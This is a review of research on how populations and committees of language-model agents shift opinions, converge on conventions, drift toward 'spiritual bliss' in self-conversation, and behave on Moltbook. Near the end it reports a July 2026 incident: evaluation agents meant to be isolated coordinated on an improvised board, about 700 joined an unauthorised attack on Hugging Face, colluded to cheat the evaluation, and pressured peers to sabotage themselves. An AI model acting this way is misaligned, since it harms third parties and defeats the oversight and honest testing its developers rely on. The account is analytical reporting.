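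Even a modest asymmetry can move a population a long way. Suppose a disagreeing agent always moves one step towards an agreeing partner, while an agreeing agent moves one step towards a disagreeing partner 60% of the time. If each is equally likely to be the reader, the average exchange produces a move of 0.2 steps towards agreement. Thirty such exchanges would cover six steps, the full length of the scale, although the drift would slow as the population converges and agents meet fewer opponents.

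In another set of runs, all 140 agents began on the disagreeing side, 101 of them at "strongly disagree". Mistral populations still moved to the agreeing side, but Llama populations did not. With the "completely different" wording, most Llama agents ended at "strongly disagree". These Llama runs are a clear exception to Cau and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to agree regardless of initial conditions.

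The Mistral populations ended outside their initial range. Averaging can't explain this, so some agents must have moved away from a partner's position or past it. In a later version of the simulation, an agent that rejects an argument moves one step in the opposite direction. An agent that mildly disagrees with a statement therefore becomes neutral when it rejects a strongly disagreeing argument, and a second such rejection moves it to mild agreement. Agents can thus come to "agree" with a statement because of how the program scores rejections, even if no agent has argued for it.

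The prompt may also have contributed. One option told an agent to "IGNORE" its own original opinion, though it was apparently meant to let the agent disregard its partner's.

A large population also doesn't guarantee many different arguments. When Mistral agents began split between the extremes, only about a fifth of the messages meant to persuade others were unique. Cau and colleagues used another program to identify logical fallacies and found that Llama agents in the evenly spread populations changed their opinion after 72% to 75% of fallacious arguments. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate for sound arguments, especially since Llama agents accepted most of what they read.

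### Agreement drift in networks

*Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) extended the ship puzzle to networks of 100 agents, mostly copies of Llama 3.1. One group began by strongly agreeing that the ship was still the same, and the other by strongly disagreeing. The researchers varied the size of each group and its homophily, the preference for connecting with one's own side. Agents connect only with the other side at a homophily of 0, have no preference at 0.5, and connect only with their own side at 1.

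With 50 agents on each side, the population moved to agreement within 20 to 40 iterations at every homophily level up to 0.75. When 70 agents began in agreement, the disagreeing minority soon disappeared. But when 70 began in disagreement, that view stayed dominant without ever becoming unanimous, and small agreeing and neutral groups survived for some time. With 90 disagreeing, strong disagreement dominated.

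The researchers named this asymmetry "agreement drift". When two agents with opposing views meet, they are more likely to move towards endorsing the statement than towards rejecting it. The researchers distinguish this from sycophancy because agents tend to move towards the same end of the scale whatever the other agent believes. The effect on the population depends on how often the two sides meet, so a large disagreeing majority can limit it.

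In another condition, agents also learned how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. Evenly split populations then converged almost at once, but usually stopped at "agree" instead of reaching "strongly agree". Populations with 70 disagreeing agents shifted towards moderate and positive views, while those with 90 settled on disagreement. This information therefore made opinions less extreme in some populations and reinforced the majority in others.

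The network simulation is weaker evidence than the earlier test with two wordings because it used only the statement that the ship was still the same. Its results therefore can't distinguish a tendency to agree from a belief about the ship. The April 2026 version of the paper also used only one run per configuration.

A later version with repeated runs makes the drift look less general. Llama agents often moved away from their starting positions, but Gemma agents mostly stayed where they began unless they were given their neighbours' opinions. In the April version, where all agents were given those opinions, Gemma agents drifted towards agreement even more strongly than Llama agents. Cau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the simulation without the rule that moves an agent away from a position it rejects.

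### Where the camps come from

At a homophily of 1, the evenly split Llama population stayed in two camps at the ends of the scale. The researchers had placed the agents in those camps at the start, and agents in one camp rarely, if ever, interacted with agents from the other, so the network preserved the initial division.

Other simulations let agents choose whom to follow and use an algorithm to decide what they read. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, societies of a hundred agents discuss political topics on a simulated social network. Part of the score that ranks posts in an agent's feed depends on how close the author's opinion is to the agent's own:

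closeness = 1 − (difference between their opinions) / 6

Opinions run from −3 to +3. For an agent at +2, a post by an author at +3 has a closeness of 0.83, and one by an author at −1 has a closeness of 0.5. The feed favours like-minded posts, as Ohagi's rule for choosing partners did, but it also depends on popularity, recency and whether the agent follows the author.

The researcher varied the agents' personalities across 991 simulations with six models and six topics. Each agent received a level for each of five standard traits, including openness and agreeableness. Some societies differed in their average trait levels, and others in how much those levels varied among members. The feed used the same formula throughout, so the formula alone can't explain differences between societies.

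Societies whose members had varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but separated less into camps. In societies with similar members, opinions were closer together, but there was little contact across the differences that remained. Either society could be called polarized, depending on whether you measure the spread of opinions or who talks to whom, so a study that measured only one would miss half of the result.

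More openness increased polarization in societies of disagreeable agents but reduced it in societies of agreeable ones. Personas can therefore change how a population divides, although agents described as disagreeable may simply be following their prompts, as with the assigned party roles.

The agents also answered factual questions in private, and societies with more contact between opposing sides were more accurate. Averaging alone can produce such a link because errors in opposite directions cancel. If two agents estimate 90 and 110 when the answer is 100, their average is exactly right, but if both estimate 90, their average is off by 10. After an adjustment for this effect, the link between contact and accuracy remained, while the links for three other measures of polarization did not. The remaining link came from differences between societies with different mixes of traits, so the traits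 may have affected both contact and accuracy.

The study also included a neutral topic in every society to reveal response habits unrelated to politics. This control showed that one apparent disagreement between model families was only a difference in how they answered questions. The same control could help in other simulations, where a bias toward agreeing can look like a change in political views.

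*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* cites a 2025 paper by Piao and colleagues, *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, as an example of such polarization arising from interaction in a network. To interpret such a result, you need to know whether the camps still form when the network doesn't favour like-minded contact, or when the agents answer repeatedly without interacting.

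### How group size changes a shared choice

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, published in PNAS in August 2026) studies how a population comes to share a convention when its agents have no personas and exchange no arguments. Two agents, drawn at random, each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. They then see each other's choice and return to the population. No agent has an incentive to make the whole population agree.

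The group had studied this game in a 2025 paper, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. According to Flint and colleagues, that paper showed that populations can settle on a shared word through encounters between pairs alone, and can favour one word even if individual agents have no preference. The new study is about how this depends on population size.

Each agent remembers at most its last five encounters. An encounter has four possible outcomes, since each partner chooses one of two words, so the number of possible memories is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each of these memories. This let them simulate thousands of agents from the recorded probabilities without running the model every time. Separate runs with the models themselves closely matched these simulations.

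They tested 11 pairs of words, chosen because earlier work had linked them to social bias, on four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. All agents in a population came from the same model. To measure an agent's own preference, the researchers used its choice before it had met anyone. In populations of 24, interaction changed this preference in three ways:

- **Magnified:** with "American" and "Mexican", agents initially favoured "Mexican", and populations chose it more often than individuals did.
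- **Created:** with "White" and "African", agents had no initial preference, but populations usually settled on "African".
- **Reversed:** with "straight" and "gay", agents initially favoured "straight", but populations usually settled on "gay".

These examples held for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but the direction could also depend on the model. The four models had almost the same individual preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of Phi-4 and QwQ tended towards "her" and populations of the other two towards "his".

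Agents that start with no preference can develop one because they don't respond to every history in the same way. In an invented example, two agents repeatedly choose A or B. At first, each chooses A half the time, so they match on A 25% of the time and on B 25% of the time. After a match, they keep their choice. After any mismatch, each chooses A 60% of the time, perhaps because A seems the safer guess. They will then settle on A in about 60% of games. If each had initially chosen A only 45% of the time, they would still settle on A in about 55% of games, reversing their initial preference.

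Both results come from how a copy responds to a mismatch, which testing one copy without a history would not show. The standard mathematical model of this game also leaves out this response. Its agents have a fixed preference, so interaction can magnify that preference but can't create or reverse one.

The size of the population determines how reliably the favoured word wins. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the results were:

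| Agents in the population | Populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

In a small population, a word that gains an early lead by chance can take over before the agents' systematic response to past encounters has much effect. If ten agents each choose at random between two words, the share choosing a given word typically varies by about 16 percentage points around one half, compared with about 1.6 points for 1,000 agents. In a large population, chance mostly cancels out, and the agents' response to past encounters pushes in the same direction each time.

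To describe very large populations, Flint and colleagues use an equation with no randomness:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k. The first term counts agents who lose that memory after an encounter. The second counts agents who gain it, where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The population stops changing when losses and gains balance, which usually means everyone remembers only one word.

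For some pairs of words, only agreement on the favoured word is stable, so a small disturbance is enough to undo agreement on the other. For other pairs, both agreements are stable, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. Large populations always start close to the same point, because every memory is empty and chance has little effect. From there they move to the favoured word.

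The population size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", but chance still mattered at around 10,000 agents for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Size can also change the direction of the outcome, since Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only with six or more agents. Large Llama populations often failed to settle on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

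This is biased consensus, not group polarization, because neither word is more extreme than the other. Flint and colleagues call it "collective misalignment", meaning a gap between what individuals prefer and what the population chooses. They do not claim that either word is better. Their agents are also rewarded for choosing the same word, while participants in a debate may have reasons to disagree.

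The researchers tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Populations still developed preferences that individuals lacked, and these grew stronger in larger populations, but it is unclear whether reversals also occur in this version. All the main populations were homogeneous, and any agent could meet any other. Flint and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents could see the whole population's choices and stopped reaching agreement once the population passed a certain size. The effect of adding agents therefore depends on what each agent can see.

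### A few agents who never change their minds

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, placed a few agents with extreme views among 104. In the prompt, they told these extremists never to change their position and set their ratings at 1 or 7 on seven-point scales. The other agents had ordinary personas and could change their ratings.

A congressional election was simulated with four recent models and, by default, five extremists placed at random. The population moved towards the extremists' ratings on every question. The table shows the average movement over three runs and all the questions.

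| Model | Movement towards the extremists, in scale points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.89 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 |

These shifts are large for a scale only six points long. Five extremists who each moved the full six points would raise the average of 104 agents by only 0.29, so most of the movement must have come from the ordinary agents. Chen and colleagues also checked whether safety training explained Claude's smaller shift, but found no refusals or disclaimers in its replies.

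Simple averaging would have had a smaller effect. Suppose that in each round every ordinary agent adopts the average opinion of all 104 agents, while the five extremists stay at 7. The distance between the ordinary agents and the extremists then shrinks by about 5% per round, or 22% over the simulation's maximum of five rounds. Agents starting at the midpoint would move about 0.7 points, and those starting at the opposite end only 1.3. For three of the models, either the extremists had much more influence than their share of the population would give them, or something else was also moving the population.

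The election results don't distinguish between these explanations, because Chen and colleagues measured how far agents moved from their initial ratings without comparing them to a population without extremists. Information about the election was also spreading through the network, and agents may have drifted towards an anchor or changed their ratings simply because they answered again. The comparison between models is still informative, since the same setup moved Claude much less than the others, but it doesn't show how many of the 2.8 or 2.9 points the extremists caused.

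Other parts of the study have better comparisons, which can show whether a few stubborn agents change the outcome. One part simulates a financial crisis with the share of extremists ranging from zero to about 10%. Another uses a repeated game in which extremists never cooperate, and includes a population without them.

Chen and colleagues describe the election populations of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen as polarized because more than 77% of agents ended near one end of a scale or the other. However, most agents had moved towards the same end while a minority stayed closer to the middle, so the populations did not split into opposing camps. The shift counts as group polarization only if the population already leaned in that direction.

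## Open-ended conversations and online networks of agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the topic, wrote the prompts and usually asked for a verdict. If two models talk without an assigned topic, there is no starting opinion to compare with the final one, but researchers can still observe how the conversation develops. On a public network of agents, researchers don't write the prompts either.

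### Two copies of Claude with nothing to settle

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and risks, describes conversations between two copies of Opus 4. Staff told the copies little more than that they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other more and more profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Late messages often contained Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or empty space that stood for silence. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to move towards from many starting points.

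Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, "eternal" in 99.5% and "love" in 95%. These shares are more informative than average counts, because a copy stuck in a loop can repeat one symbol hundreds of times. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses.

The copies seem to have reached this state partly because they had to keep talking. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage. Some of the later text may be what two polite copies write when they have run out of things to say and a program keeps requesting another message. Claude also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests,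 in which it had a specific task or role. The reason is less clear there, although some of those conversations may also have continued after the task was finished.

This looks like a shift to the extreme in tone, since both copies start out warm and finish ecstatic. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic's Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton described it as a kind of feedback loop between two Claudes. Testing that would require something like the re-answering control, with one copy writing for just as long without a partner. Anthropic's account of these conversations doesn't include such a control.

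### Which other models do this

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran similar conversations with seven models. Each model had five conversations with a copy of itself, each starting from "Hello!" and lasting 60 messages. The prompt told both copies that they were AI agents talking to another AI agent and were free to explore any direction "that calls to you".

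A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each finished conversation and assigned it to one of six phases, from "initialization" to "symbolic compression". The researchers counted the last two phases as spiritual bliss. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored overlapping 14-message stretches to show when each phase began. Four models reached the bliss phases within the first half of their conversations and stayed there.

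| Model | Phases it mostly ended in | How one example ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bliss | Gratitude and "peaceful silence" |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Bliss | Both copies repeating "Presence" |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Bliss | Reflections on the words "We met" |
| Qwen3 235B | Bliss | Near-identical short poems about quiet |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Earlier | Advice on making a PDF of a myth the copies had written |
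| Grok 4.3 | Earlier | The latest filings in what seems to be an invented lawsuit |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Earlier | – |

The scoring has some weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own conversations along with the others. The sixth phase is also defined partly by surface features, such as compressed prose and repeated words, which appear whenever a conversation ends in farewells. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore accepted that phase only if the conversation had already spent several stretches in the fourth phase or later.

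A scale that tracks progress toward only one end state can't register a different one. The judge put the Grok example in the first phase, "initialization", but those copies seem to have settled into a loop that wasn't spiritual, since their last messages all begin with almost the same sentence about staying "inside the flood docket".

The researchers suggest that the attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue rather than from a particular model or prompt. Their results don't fit this well, because three of the seven models mostly stayed out of the attractor. The first message also mattered. With the same prompt, all five DeepSeek conversations that opened with "Hello!" reached the bliss phases, but none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem did. A safer conclusion is that several models from different companies share this tendency when they have no task.

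### A change of style or of view?

A copy that writes about cosmic unity may have changed its stated beliefs or only its way of writing. To find out which, Lopez-Sola and colleagues put finished conversations into the prompts of six of the models, then gave those models two surveys. One has 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The other has 42 questions on subjects such as morality, free will and the nature of truth.

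After a conversation, the models rated the world higher on all four qualities, which brought their ratings closer to the average for people. They also became more likely to say that moral standards and truth are relative and that nature is conscious, and less likely to explain the world in mechanical terms. The prompt alone produced part of the rise in ratings, and adding the conversation raised them further.

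However, most of these changes also occurred in conversations without the spiritual ending. Of the 30 conversations, 21 reached the bliss phases and 9 did not. In both groups, the models moved towards belief in moral relativism and a conscious nature, and raised most of their ratings of the world. In the bliss conversations, the models also moved away from belief in free will, but the two groups came largely from different models, so this difference may have little to do with bliss.

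The conversations also affected how models responded to unrelated requests, which a change in writing style alone would not explain. Models with room to improve gave safe answers to harmful requests more often after a conversation, and the increase was larger when the conversation had ended in bliss. But DeepSeek's answers also became safer after a conversation about arithmetic, so the spiritual content may not matter much here either.

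Claude Haiku 4.5 instead became less willing to take a position after a conversation. It answered all 42 questions of the longer survey when its prompt included no conversation, and declined all 42 when its prompt included one. Its stated reason was that the conversation had established the model's uncertainty about its own nature, so it shouldn't claim to be certain about contested questions.

The spiritual end state is therefore mainly a change of style and subject, though some stated opinions also change. It would be a stretch to call this a lasting change of view, because the model's weights stay the same and a new conversation starts without any of it. The surveys measure only what a model answers while the old transcript is still in its prompt. Prompting can also easily change Claude's statements about itself. Eleos AI Research, which assessed Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic's system card,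 found that simple differences in prompting could make the model insist that it was a person or largely dismiss the idea that its welfare mattered.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote on it, and people can only watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected the first month of activity by 148,335 agents, totalling about a million posts and 3.2 million comments.

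About 57% of the posts were machine-readable commands for trading a token called mbc-20 rather than conversation, and 356,389 of these commands appeared on a single day. About 66% of posts received no comments, and only 2.9% of the connections between agents were mutual, with each agent commenting on the other.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to label hostile messages, which they defined as open antagonism towards another agent. On average, 13.7% of the comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When an early comment was hostile, the hostile share of later comments rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. Most comments under hostile posts were still not hostile. Contentious topics may explain some of the link, since they can provoke both hostile posts and hostile comments.

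Most hostile comments received no reply, and most of the replies they did receive were neutral. The researchers interpret this as agents choosing to disengage instead of escalating. That may be right, but comments rarely get replies anywhere on Moltbook, so showing that agents avoid conflict would require comparing how often hostile and ordinary comments get a reply.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for longer-lasting influence. Each time an agent commented on a post, they compared what the agent had posted before with what it posted afterwards:

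influence = (similarity of its next 20 posts to that post) − (similarity of its previous 20 posts to that post)

If the average similarity rose from 0.30 to 0.35, for example, the influence would be 0.05. The measured average influence was about zero, and the results looked similar when Li and colleagues substituted a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. They call this "interaction without influence".

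Upvotes made no difference to what agents posted next either. Each agent's posts were divided into successive groups of ten, and each group was compared with the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring posts in the group before it. The later posts were no more like the highest-scoring posts than the lowest-scoring ones, and shuffling the scores at random gave nearly the same results. Agents also did not converge on the site's average content over time, and the most influential accounts kept changing from day to day.

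By contrast, Feng and colleagues concluded that the reward of upvotes makes agents drift from their public descriptions of themselves. They compared the posts each agent wrote before and after its most upvoted post with its description. For 71% of 9,214 agents, the later posts matched the description less well, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

The two findings are compatible, because an agent can move away from its description without moving towards whatever earned it upvotes. But Li and colleagues' test better isolates the effect of upvotes, since shuffling the scores leaves the order of the posts unchanged. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, the posts after the reward are also later posts, and their data show agents drifting from their descriptions over their first week anyway. The many trading commands could also have contributed if the comparison included them, because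 a trading command resembles hardly any agent's description.

Neither study measured opinions. The similarity scores mostly reflect what a post is about, so an agent that argued against AI rights one week and for them the next might appear not to have changed its position. The influence test also needs about 40 posts from an agent, while the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data made seven. The test therefore covers a small, unusually active minority, which may be harder to influence than the rest.

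Agents did respond to each other in more immediate ways. Of 886 posts that discussed the trading commands in communities devoted to other subjects, 34% were complaints. Feng and colleagues also cite a study by Md Motaleb Hossen Manik and Ge Wang, which found that posts with instructions others could act on were more likely to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. An agent can object to a post, or warn others about it, without changing what anyone posts later.

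### Who controls the agents

Li and colleagues describe Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. Only agents can post, but a person can still tell an agent what to write. Feng and colleagues cite Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which used the timing of activity to separate human-influenced agents from autonomous ones and found that people had started many of the viral phenomena. Operators may therefore be responsible for much of the most striking content, though this finding doesn't show what share of ordinary posts they were responsible for. The burst of trading commands also looks more like the result of scripts or instructions than of agents persuading each other, but the post counts can't confirm that.

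The hidden instructions make other changes hard to interpret too. Only 22% of the agents had a public description of at least 50 characters, and even that may not match the private prompt. If an operator rewrites the prompt or switches models, the agent's posts may change in a way that looks like social influence.

Moltbook also has no control group of the same agents posting without reading each other, so a camp of like-minded agents could come from discussion or from owners who gave their agents similar instructions. Feng and colleagues cite Yukun Jiang and others, who found that attention on the site concentrated around polarizing narratives, but they measured what agents looked at rather than whether the agents' views moved apart.

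### The July 2026 incident

Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seem to have influenced each other much more. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), messages on the board encouraged participation. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack after one of them shared an early success, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group's wider effort to cheat on the evaluation, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". As part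 of that effort, agents acting as recruiters also pressed others to run experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. One recruiter told another agent that it had no score left to lose and that its help could save hundreds. Some messages did restrain agents, with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, but METR describes these as ways to manage shared infrastructure and keep agents out of each other's way. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they had a reason to cheat before they read any messages. There was no comparison group with the same opportunity but no board, so we can't tell how many agents would have joined the attack without encouragement.

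## Using committees of models on value questions

Developers already use groups of models for judgments that can't be checked against an answer key. Sachdeva and van Nuenen list experiments in arbitration, mental health support and dispute resolution, and commercial products in which models debate business deals or stand in for a focus group.

You can test a committee of models on factual questions by giving it a few hundred whose answers you know. This would show how often its unanimous answers are right, whether its confident members deserve more weight, and whether right answers persuade more members than wrong ones. You can't run this test on a question such as whether euthanasia should be legal. A unanimous yes could mean that the members found the strongest position, that they learned the same opinion from the same text, or that they argued until the last dissenter gave in.

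Researchers sometimes use public opinion in place of an answer key. This tests whether a committee represents the public's views, which may be what its user wants, but it doesn't test whether the committee's answers are right, because most of the public can be mistaken about a moral question.

### The case for discussion

In a discussion, one member may raise something the others missed, such as the legal risk of a policy, or show another member that two of its views conflict. A discussion also leaves a written record of reasons, which a bare vote does not. *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Todorov, Müller and colleagues) cites a 2018 study of people by Joaquin Navajas and others, in which small groups that talked and reached a consensus gave more accurate answers than large crowds of people who answered separately. The questions in that study had right answers, though.

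Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, makes the best published case for the written record. He judges a panel of models by the range of justifications it brings out and by how easily a reader can trace them, and does not treat agreement as success. His system, ADEPT, has six personas debate a question and then vote by secret ballot. OpenAI's o3 model played all of them. In the trial, a hospital system had 32 ventilators for 58 patients and had to choose one of four rules:

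- **Reassess:** give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check again every 48 hours, and move a ventilator if its user's prospects worsen.
- **Lottery for ties:** rank patients by prognosis and settle ties by a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and health service staff.
- **One allocation:** rank patients once, and never take a ventilator away for someone else's benefit.
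- **Essential workers:** reassess as in the first rule, but give essential workers extra points.

Zohny ran two panels that differed in two of their six members.

| Persona | Vote in the first panel | Vote in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reassess | Lottery for ties |
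| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | One allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | – |
| Care ethicist | Lottery for ties | – |
| Deontologist | – | One allocation |
| Legal adviser | – | Lottery for ties |

Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two, but three of the four continuing personas changed their votes when the new members joined. (The abstract says all four changed position.) In the second panel, the legal adviser argued that no English authority supported taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The nurse then voted for the lottery, and the consequentialist began to count lawsuits and lost public trust against moving ventilators.

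Zohny ran each panel only once, and the model's output was partly random, so some votes might have changed if he had run the same panel again. The consequentialist's figures are also unreliable. In the first debate, it claimed that reassessing would save roughly six to nine more people than rules that never move a ventilator. In the second, it claimed that the lottery would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, or about one person at most among 58 patients. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny acknowledges that the personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist. Readers can at least find such problems by checking his record.

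However, some of the reasons recorded in a debate transcript may have had little effect on the vote. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to emphasize empathy, the models appealed to it 20% to 40% more, but the course of their debates barely changed.

### The case for separate answers

If the models on a committee answer separately, they can't copy each other, and a user can see how much they disagree. This is useful even if a question has no right answer. A user who sees a three-to-two vote knows that the models are divided, but a discussion can hide that division. When three models took turns judging each of a set of Reddit disputes, they reached consensus on nearly all of them, although the researchers had chosen the disputes because people disagreed about them.

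Todorov and colleagues offer the strongest published evidence against relying on discussion. They gave five models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B, 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The dilemmas were modeled on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. Each model first voted privately. If the votes were not unanimous, the models read each other's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds. The models were unanimous on 36% of dilemmas before debate and 95% after.

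Todorov and colleagues measured how strongly each of nine attributes affected the models' choices and compared this with its effect on people's choices. A gap of zero means the models weighed the attribute exactly as people did.

| Attribute | Gap, first votes | Gap, group decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| More or fewer lives | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Social status | 0.01 | 0.17 |
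| Age | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Average of all nine | 0.21 | 0.32 |

They conclude that discussion replaced graded preferences with simple rules such as "always save humans", and that committees need "explicit safeguards against norm collapse". They don't claim that the group decisions were morally worse.

The comparison lacks a majority vote of the first answers, which may matter a great deal. The first column counts every model's vote separately, while the second counts one verdict per dilemma, and turning votes into a verdict exaggerates any majority. The published scores imply that people spared the humans about 79% of the time, the models' first votes about 81%, and the groups about 98%. If the five models had voted without talking, and their disagreements were unrelated, the majority would have spared the humans about 97% of the time. On this attribute, counting alone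 could explain nearly the whole change. A majority vote therefore does not protect against this kind of extremity, and a committee has to report the vote count to preserve disagreement.

The scores for one of the nine attributes, obeying the law, also look wrong. They imply that the models preferred to spare people who crossed illegally. But in a discussion that Todorov and colleagues print, four of the five models chose from the start to sacrifice children who had crossed on red, mostly because the children had broken the law. If the sign of the scores is reversed, correcting it would lower both averages by about the same amount, so the average gap would still grow.

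### Panels with assigned views

In 2009 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different kind of committee for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. It is an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls the idea "under-specified" and invites readers to work out the details.

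Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a version with language models as delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer, and the other delegates then revise it in turn to suit their own theories. Finally, every delegate scores every answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest weighted total wins:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

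Here s is a delegate's score for an answer and w is the probability the user assigns to that delegate's theory. Suppose castaways must divide scarce food, and a user assigns probabilities of 0.5 to utilitarianism, 0.3 to deontology and 0.2 to virtue ethics. The three delegates, in that order, give 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 to feeding people according to how much they contribute, for a weighted total of 0.57. They give 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 to meeting everyone's basic needs first and then rewarding work, for a total of 0.72. This compromise is chosen, although the utilitarian delegate scored the other answer higher.

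The total is meaningful only if the delegates use the scale in the same way. A delegate that scores every answer between 0.45 and 0.55 has almost no influence, whatever its weight. Ouwerx and colleagues also worried that delegates would abandon their own theories to please the others, so the design rewards a delegate for a winning revision only if the revision still fits that delegate's theory well enough.

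The test covered only the scoring step, in which the parliament's error was 57.3% lower than that of a single model asked for one number. Only the parliament's prompts contained worked examples, which may explain much of the improvement.

A panel can also represent political parties. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B on the 2019 manifestos of Flemish parties and had three of them negotiate a coalition agreement on 22 policy topics. Another agent mediated and refined a draft over four rounds. In all three simulations, the nationalist N-VA had the most influence on the text, ahead of the Christian democrats and the liberals. Clauses that came from a manifesto tended to match the real 2019 agreement, while those the agents made up during the negotiation did not.

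The ranking was stable, so the procedure gives repeatable results, but its design favoured the N-VA. The mediator ran on the N-VA's version of the model and received figures for each party's bargaining power. In early tests with an untrained model as mediator, the agreement favoured moderate parties, even though that mediator had the same figures. So a committee's result can depend on which model drafts the compromise, and a model with no assigned side may not be neutral.

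Panels like these can show what a given set of views would agree on, but the user has to choose the views and their weights. A model can also mediate between people instead of replacing them. Zohny describes the "Habermas Machine", which drafted joint statements for politically divided groups and incorporated criticism from the minority. People rated its statements as fairer than statements written by human mediators.

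### Decision rules and assigned dissenters

Every committee needs a rule for turning its members' answers into a result. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), about 21% of debate systems continue until all members agree, and about 13% have a judge weigh the arguments.

In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues compared seven decision rules on questions with known answers, using three expert personas played by Llama 3 8B. Under the consensus rules, the personas worked towards one shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they discussed several answers for three rounds and then voted. The table shows average scores in percent. The voting average leaves out approval voting, in which each persona can vote for any number of answers.

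| Task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. However, the advantage of voting comes entirely from two tasks, and the decision rule also changed how long the groups talked. Consensus groups finished after 1.4 rounds on average, and voting groups after 3.4.

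This advice is hard to apply to value questions, because nobody can check whether a question about euthanasia is more like a science exam or a murder mystery. The findings about how the models behaved are easier to apply. Approval voting failed to produce a decision 59% of the time, because agreeable members often approved every option. Stricter consensus rules worked better on reading questions that the text didn't answer. A committee on value questions could similarly give no recommendation unless its members agree, but agreement should be judged by the answers they give separately before discussion, since discussion makes models agree so easily.

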